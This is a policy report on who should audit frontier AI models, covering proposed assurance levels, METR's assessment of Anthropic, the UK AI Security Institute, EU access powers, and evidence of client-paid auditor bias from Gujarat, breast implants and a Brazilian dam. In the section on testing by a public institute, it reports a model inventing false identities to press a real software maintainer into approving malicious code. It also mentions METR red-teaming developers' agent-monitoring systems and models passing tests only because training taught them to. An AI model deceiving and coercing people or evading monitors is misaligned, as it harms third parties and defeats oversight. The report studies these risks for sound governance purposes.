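Some people who want outsiders to assess frontier models would give the work to specialist evaluators founded for the purpose, or to public institutes, rather than to the established testing companies. Both proposals rest on the premise that an assessor mainly needs staff who understand the models and access to information that only the developer has.

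Specialist evaluators need someone to fund them, and they rely on developers for access to models. Taxes fund a public institute, but it still needs a developer's permission to test a model unless a law gives it the right to do so.

### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue in detail for using private specialists. They want auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge developers' systems and practices against the law, industry practice and the developers' own policies. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

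They compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except incidents that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and incidents that did no great harm. The comparison is a fair check on whether the list misses common problems, but the database can't include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet.

The audit would look at the whole company instead of one model. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about a model and still wrong about the company's risks:

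- The public chatbot is well controlled, but staff use a riskier model internally.
- The model stays the same, but the company changes the filters, tools or instructions around it after the test.
- Each component is safe on its own, but the combination isn't, for instance when other software lets the model carry out long chains of actions.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could copy the model's parameters from the company's training servers.

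Changes after testing are also the main problem with product certificates for AI. The proposed remedy is to list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to let the finding expire when any of them changes. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and would return after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor for changes between reviews.

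An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor also examines an organisation, but mostly by reviewing its documents and routines. A frontier auditor would test the models as well, and at the higher levels would repeat some of the company's tests to check whether it had run them as described.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit. Its cost figures are the authors' own rough estimates.

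| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also safety documentation, records of computing power, past incidents and staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
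| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, their training data and the relevant internal communications | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware, with surprise inspections by several separate teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without further research. AAL-4 is intended for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

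AAL-1 gives quite weak assurance. A typical conclusion would be that auditors with three weeks and access over the internet found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could miss an ability that takes more skill to bring out, and would have no way to notice a model the company hadn't mentioned. But readers of such a conclusion at least learn how long the auditors had and what they could see, which they can't learn from most of the seals now on sale.

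Access is a harder problem than money, which is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels because a million dollars is a small sum for a leading AI developer. An auditor at AAL-2 or above sees information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. The authors suggest borrowing methods from company takeovers, in which a small team reads the sensitive files in a closed room. They also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do. This rule gives auditors some leverage without any legal power, provided that someone outside the company reads the report and cares about the conclusion.

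### Payment and the AEF-1 standard

Specialist evaluators already have a standard for their own conduct. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the field, recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, and cite it for several rules:

- Payment must not depend on the result.
- Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
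- Evaluators choose their own methods and criteria for success.
- The contract sets out what each side may do with the access and the information.

The paper describes these rules as necessary but insufficient. An evaluator whose fee is fixed in advance can still worry about getting the next contract or keeping its access. The paper therefore calls for payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

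They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, public terms of engagement, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. These conditions are hard to meet in a field where many of the experts have worked for a frontier developer and still hold its shares, so the proposal allows exceptions. For example, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's lead if the auditor discloses and justifies it.

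The limit on income from any single client is even harder to meet. Auditors in other industries typically treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests raising the threshold or having auditors also take other clients. An established testing company would easily stay below either limit, because a $1 million audit is a negligible part of revenue in the billions.

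The plan resembles the established companies' system in other ways too. It calls for an accreditation programme for frontier auditors and for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the Enron scandal. It also allows large professional firms to work with specialists as partners or subcontractors. One author works for UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, and others work for METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models. Some authors therefore belong to organisations that would gain from more auditing, so their advice to give the work to private auditors deserves the same scepticism as TÜV-Verband's advice to use testing companies.

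### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best available example of what an evaluator can produce with deep access. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. Donations pay for most of its work, and it refuses them from employees of frontier developers. It says it has accepted no money from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free.

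METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can check the results. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The material included scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

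METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for models from all developers together was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

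METR's access to a confidential report affected what the public learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version, which METR could read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

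The small difference between "not yet two" and 1.97 matters because a factor of two was the line Anthropic had chosen to write about, and a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. No outsider working only from public documents could have made that criticism with much confidence.

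### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed key measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks, as Bot Mutiny reports.

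Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. The argument has some force, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing instructions for accelerating it further would be counterproductive. But a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing number, and the public couldn't tell whether the reason was sincere.

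METR's terms at least allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is more than a buyer usually learns from a TÜV certificate, because certifiers don't publish their files either. But no accreditation body can inspect METR's files as it can a certifier's, so the public has to trust METR's judgement alone.

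Someone else could read the full report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment, suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report. Either approach would let someone check METR's reasoning without helping Anthropic's competitors.

### How far METR depends on Anthropic

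Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Halfway through the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. An AAL-2 auditor would normally see records of how a company allocates its computing power, so in this respect the assessment fell short of the level that its length and interviews suggest. METR pointed out that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

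The terms have varied a good deal within a single year:

- In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains.
- For a review published in October, Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from the company's internal report.
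- For the November assessment, Anthropic gave far more access and then redacted heavily.

More access therefore came with more redaction. This is unsurprising, since evaluators who see more have more confidential information they could disclose, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer is.

Anthropic announced a further step in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was starting to give a METR team access like an employee's, and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its conditions for evaluators included having expertise in frontier models and owning no shares in the company. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic, the company being assessed, wrote them and decided who met them.

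*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. It responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that the two are too close socially. METR had disclosed some of this itself, including that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

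The November assessment came seven weeks after the essay and weakens its argument about social ties, since METR published conclusions that were less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own account. But the dropped check supports Gyges's point about authority, because a bank can't tell a supervisor to stop looking at its loans. Conflicts of interest will also keep occurring while so few experts are available. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

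METR is also limited by its size. Its website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which would pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits at the estimated $1 million each. METR would probably run out of qualified people before it ran out of money.

An evaluator with access to several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that limits evaluators' access after reading about these incidents may be using them as an excuse, or it may just be careful.

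METR's record elsewhere suggests that skilled outsiders do find vulnerabilities. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another specialist group, reported similar results at OpenAI after another three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its working systems. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny, but an auditor with a right to return could have done so.

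Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks that third parties have valuable roles, but that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test only because its training taught it to. If Cotra is right, opaque expert judgement is especially dangerous now, because researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards at all. Her argument counts against a TÜV certificate for frontier models even more than against METR's reports, since a certificate shows less of the reasoning.

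### The UK AI Security Institute

A public institute avoids some of these problems because it needs neither donations nor clients. The British government opened the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding and is part of the government's science and technology department. Its staff test what advanced models can do, focusing on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. They also advise the government and publish research. The institute is not a regulator, issues no certificates and can't stop a developer from releasing a model.

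In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, which few if any private evaluators could match. It has also had better access than most evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer does, but that in a few collaborations government institutes could also see some models' written reasoning and some internal documents. A state can also offer what a private evaluator can't, such as staff with security clearance and knowledge from its intelligence services.

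The institute has also tested a technical solution to the confidentiality problem with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The evaluation runs inside protected hardware, so the evaluator doesn't see the model's parameters and the developer doesn't see the test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, this has so far worked only on small systems that nobody uses in practice.

Testing by a public institute still carries risks. Anthropic reported that during one of the institute's tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Anyone who tests capable agents runs this kind of risk, including a TÜV company. But a member of the public has a clearer route to complain about a government body than about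 a private evaluator with a confidential contract.

### When a developer says no

The UK institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold models showed how much its access depends on goodwill. Developers that cooperate get free expert testing and stay on good terms with a government that may also be a customer. These incentives are weaker when a model is commercially secret, the launch is urgent, or the developer expects a bad result, so an assessor that depends on consent is most likely to be refused when testing would be most useful.

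A developer that refuses testing currently faces few consequences. The institute could announce the refusal, which would embarrass the company but make the next negotiation harder. The government could refuse to buy AI from companies that don't let outsiders test it. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into public procurement, especially in health and defence. This would put pressure on companies that want government contracts, without requiring a new regulator.

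American testing is voluntary as well. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the testing framework the United States introduced in August 2026 relies on developers' consent. According to Anthropic, companies have also promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A voluntary scheme can start quickly and change as methods improve, but it also lets each company decide how much an outsider sees. The promise to work with evaluators leaves open which ones and on what terms.

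EU law goes further. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the models and fine developers that refuse. It can use this power only for certain purposes, such as checking compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient or investigating serious risks to society. TÜV-Verband wants routine testing before every release, which Article 92 does not provide. But the article does give a public body a way to seek access when a developer refuses, and that body need not employ every expert itself. The Commission's AI Office already pays METR for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

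Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute has no comparable record yet. It could give German authorities staff who understand frontier models and test the models that developers offer. But under the AI Act, the Commission, not a national institute, can demand access to a general-purpose model. The institute's influence on American developers may therefore depend on how closely it works with the Commission, unless the German parliament gives it its own powers.

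### Political pressure and public laboratories

A public institute depends on ministers for its budget and its instructions. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its AI institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the US government removed "Safety" from its own institute's name and gave it a mission centred on standards, national security and American competitiveness. These changes show that a government can change which risks its testers look for, though neither shows that anyone altered a test result. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or buys their products for its armed forces, has a motive to make such changes.

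Brundage and colleagues give further reasons not to rely mainly on governments. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. Leaving both the rules and the audits to the state would also concentrate power over AI. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with governments setting minimum standards for independence and competence and punishing negligent audits. The British institute's record counts against the claim about hiring, at least for a government willing to spend enough. The argument about power is stronger, particularly where the same government wants to use the model for surveillance or war.

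An institute can also fund outside work. The UK AI Security Institute is both a partner of METR and one of its donors. This spreads expertise beyond the government and makes METR less dependent on private philanthropy. It also makes specialist evaluators and public institutes less separate than they appear in the debate, and a political decision in London could affect a private evaluator's funding.

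France's LNE, the national laboratory for metrology and testing, belongs to the state but tests and certifies products for paying clients, much as a TÜV company does. It has tested AI systems for many years and since 2021 has offered a certificate for the processes by which companies develop AI. It also belongs to INESIA, the network of public bodies that France set up in 2025 to evaluate the safety of AI. LNE has long experience in working out how to measure things reliably, which AI testing badly needs. But it relies on fees, so despite being publicly owned it faces commercial pressure, which the UK institute avoids by charging developers nothing.

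The most promising arrangement may be for a public body to hold a legal right of access and pay specialists to use it. The specialists would no longer need the developer's permission, and the public body would not have to match AI industry salaries for every skill. The public body could also read what the developer keeps out of the published report. If METR had been working for such a body in November, Anthropic could still have kept its methods from competitors, but it could not have decided alone to end the check of its computing power.

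## Does an assessor paid by the client report fairly?

Assessors whom the client chooses and pays sometimes report far too favourably. The best evidence is a randomised trial in India, in which auditors reported pollution more honestly once somebody else assigned them, paid them and checked their work. Studies of car emissions tests and factory audits also suggest this bias, but their results are easier to explain in other ways. Three disasters involving certified products or sites show how assessments fail, but not how often payment is the cause. No comparable study of AI assessments seems to exist.

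### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The court that set up the scheme added safeguards: a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

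Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested other terms in cooperation with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, that needed an audit by a private firm. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, on new terms for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new terms differed in four ways:

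- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), fixed in advance. Plants that hired their own auditor reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

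Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants on the old terms, whose auditors did not expect it. The percentages below follow from the study's estimates for all pollutants together:

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
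| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new terms therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports. Correcting for the plants that never submitted an audit reduces the improvement from 23 points to 19.

Under the old terms, 73% of the auditors' readings for dust from boiler chimneys were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat visits found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Carelessness can't explain the false reports, because careless auditors would err in both directions. The price of an audit suggests how they came about. Many auditors who charged 24,000 rupees had probably not taken all the samples, since Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

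Nine audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of terms, the readings showed compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants on the new terms. This may be the most important result of the trial, because it means that the new terms made the same firm report more honestly and did not simply attract more honest firms.

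About six months after the last audits, plants on the new terms also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, because the regulator was likely to act on honest audits only at those plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

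### Why the trial can't single out payment

The researchers changed all the terms at once, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could still look for a lenient one. If auditors were paid more but faced no repeat visits, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

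Two findings hint at the separate effects, but they are weaker evidence than the main result because they don't come from random assignment. Reported pollution at the plants on the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate at plants on the old terms after a repeat visit to one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

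Both hints concern checking auditors and rewarding accuracy, not who pays the fee. The trial shows that when clients chose and paid lightly supervised auditors, the result was false reports on a large scale, and that a different arrangement mostly fixed this. It does not prove that payment by the client corrupts audits, although people often cite it as proof. A government that only moved the fees into a central fund could not count on the same improvement.

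The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues point out that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Car tests, factory audits and credit ratings

Many American states leave vehicle emissions tests to private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at a higher rate, and were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A driver whose car fails can switch garages more easily in a town with five than in a town with one, so garages with more competitors have more reason to be lenient. The effect should be stronger where garages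 can't compete on price, since leniency is then one of the few ways left to attract customers.

Areas with more garages might have higher pass rates because their cars are newer or better maintained, but that would not so easily explain why a garage loses more business by failing a customer when it has rivals nearby. Bennett and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms. But Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, models markets with many small firms and finds that such markets can resist misconduct, for example if firms respond to new rivals by specialising.

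If Bennett and colleagues are right, designating more notified bodies, the obvious way to shorten their queues, creates a problem for EU product law because each new body gives a manufacturer one more place to go after a refusal.

Western brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check wages, working hours and safety. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had been to the factory before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

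Here, too, nobody assigned the payer at random. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have prepared for it, or may run a better factory to begin with, and in either case a report of fewer violations would be accurate. The finding about returning teams is just as ambiguous, since the factory may have corrected its faults after the earlier visit. But if it means that auditors grow lenient with people they know, it weakens the case for repeat visits, which are one of the testing companies' selling points. The finding about training illustrates how incompetence can look exactly like bias, since both produce short lists of faults.

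Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because two agencies can rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of a company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake with it. This would be expected if fees influence judgement, and differences between good and bad companies can't easily explain it. The finding also suggests that Lloyd's Register had a sound reason for charging the readers of its ship ratings.

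### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, and TÜV Rheinland was its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file and certified the design. The file named an approved gel made by Nusil, but PIP had been filling many implants with a different, unauthorised gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed.

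TÜV Rheinland's job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But the body had to take all necessary steps if there were signs that a device might not comply.

The French dispute is therefore mostly about whether there were such signs. According to the 25 May 2023 ruling of France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, 2023), the evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought none of the approved gel, Nusil, in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants of the certified type that year. It deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from the database but never faked purchases of Nusil. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and at later audits. The court accepted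 that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

The courts took ten years to reach this ruling. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company responsible in 2013. An appeal court cleared them in 2015, and hundreds of women had to pay back their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In a parallel case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability in February 2021. It admitted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not prove they had the certified model (Cour d'appel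 d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but overturned the damages. The appeal court had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have noticed it before November 2004. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation also objected to a later starting date, September 2006, because the gel purchases had looked wrong before then. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, it sent the open questions to the appeal court in Lyon, along with the claims of more than 200 women in Sweden that a court in Versailles had rejected. The Lyon court's judgments could be appealed again.

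German courts reached the opposite conclusion. The Federal Court of Justice rejected a pensioner's claim for €40,000 in June 2017, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and none against it, and adds that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

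TÜV Rheinland says in its defence that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. French criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud, and that finding became final in 2018, as the company stresses in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). The company could still have been negligent if it overlooked evidence of the fraud that was available to it.

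The May 2023 ruling concerns carelessness and does not find that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its fees. The fees may have influenced it, because the rules allowed unannounced visits without requiring them, and a firm that depends on its client's goodwill has a reason to avoid them. But an assessor on a public salary could also have failed to compare the gel purchases with the number of implants. EU law has since made unannounced audits of device makers compulsory, a protection that TÜV-Verband fears the current reform would largely remove.

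### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

The collapse of a dam at Brumadinho in Brazil gives much more direct evidence of pressure from a client. The dam held back waste from an iron ore mine owned by the company Vale. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, and the mud killed 270 people, many of them Vale workers in a canteen below the dam.

Brazilian law required the owner to submit regular declarations that the dam was stable. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary signed declarations in June and September 2018. To do so, its engineers had to inspect the dam, study the data from its instruments and calculate a safety factor, which is the strength of the dam divided by the load on it. For the kind of failure in which wet waste suddenly turns liquid, they calculated 1.09, a margin of 9%. Experts whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3.

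In a May 2018 email that investigators later found, one of the engineers wrote that the dam would probably not pass and that strictly speaking they could not sign. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway, as it always did. After the collapse, he told police that he had felt at risk of losing the contract. Prosecutors say Vale had replaced another consulting firm, Tractebel, after it disagreed about the safety factor. If so, Vale switched to an auditor whose answer suited it better, as the plants in Gujarat could under the old terms.

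State prosecutors in Minas Gerais charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and the case later moved to the federal courts. The town of Brumadinho and relatives of victims sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the court held a first hearing in September 2021. By late 2025, neither case had produced a final judgment on TÜV SÜD's responsibility. The company denies legal liability and says its declarations followed the rules of the time.

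Whatever the courts decide, the email shows that an engineer knew what the calculation implied, and the subsidiary signed. He lacked a way to refuse without putting the contract at risk, and more expertise would not have given him one.

### RINA and the Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because the windows had bars and exits were locked. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers child labour, working hours, and health and safety.

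An SA8000 auditor has to visit the site, read the records and interview workers, and the health and safety part covers fire protection. RINA had left the audit to a local Pakistani firm. Barred windows and blocked exits are easy to see, so either the auditors did not look properly, the factory hid the problem during the visit, or someone decided not to report it, and only the last would be bias.

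A court in Karachi ruled in 2020 that the fire was arson connected with extortion and sentenced two men to death. An audit could not have prevented arson, but working exits would have saved many of the workers. In January 2019, a German court dismissed a lawsuit by victims against the factory's main customer, the discount retailer KiK, because the claims came too late. RINA was not a party to that case. Victims' groups also complained about RINA to Italian prosecutors and to Italy's contact point for the OECD's guidelines on business conduct. The talks at the contact point ended without an agreement. By late 2025, no court had held RINA liable.

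Cases like these show how an assessment can go wrong, and the email from Brazil shows it more clearly than statistics could. But they don't show how often it happens. These three certificates are well known because people died or fell ill, while nobody counts the dams that an auditor refused to declare stable. A single disaster also doesn't show whether an assessor paid differently would have done better.

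### Do reputation and liability keep assessors honest?

The established companies can reply that a scandal would harm them far more than it would have harmed a small auditor in Gujarat, and that they can more easily withstand losing a client.

The evidence partly supports this argument. In a separate article, Duflo and colleagues found signs that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms. But they add that in the United States, reporting did not stay reliable without public oversight even in very concentrated markets, referring partly to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis.

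The companies' growth since the scandals does not suggest that clients punished them severely. TÜV SÜD's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* shows revenue rising every year from €2,667 million in 2021 to €3,639 million in 2025, an increase of 36%. TÜV Rheinland's revenue grew by 9.7% in 2025 to €2.98 billion, and its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) names trust as its strongest growth driver. These figures are only rough evidence, because the companies might have grown faster without the scandals and inflation accounts for part of the increase. Still, if Brumadinho had driven away many clients who need their lifts inspected, the revenue figures would probably show some sign of it.

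One reason may be that the clients are not the people who suffer from a false certificate. A manufacturer wants an assessor that the public respects and that will probably say yes. A scandal hurts the assessor only if it makes the certificate less useful for selling products or satisfying a regulator. Where the law requires a certificate, a manufacturer needs one whatever the public thinks. An assessor's reputation also suffers only if somebody discovers the false report. A dam collapse is obvious, but the false readings in Gujarat came to light only because researchers paid for a second set of measurements.

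Liability can hurt a testing company more. Before the ruling of May 2023, a French appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women whose claims the court in Aix admitted received that much, the total would be about €223 million, slightly more than the 2025 operating profit of TÜV SÜD, a company of similar size. Thirteen cases may not be typical, and insurance might cover part of the sum, but such an amount would be serious for any testing company.

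A manager at TÜV Rheinland in 2004 would still have been right to discount the risk of liability heavily. The judgments came many years later, contradicted each other and depended on where the victims sued. Courts also ask whether an assessor did what the rules required, not whether it did all it could to find the truth. Liability therefore gives assessors a strong reason to follow the prescribed procedure and document that they did, but it does little to make up for a weak procedure, as the one for unannounced visits was.

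### How much of this applies to AI

AI assessors have the same basic motive to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat, since developers usually choose and pay them. But the Gujarat results are not a good estimate of how large the effect would be in AI assurance. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors or countries. The Gujarat auditors were small firms that competed on price for routine work. TÜV SÜD and BSI are accredited and have more to lose, so they would probably not invent measurements on that scale.

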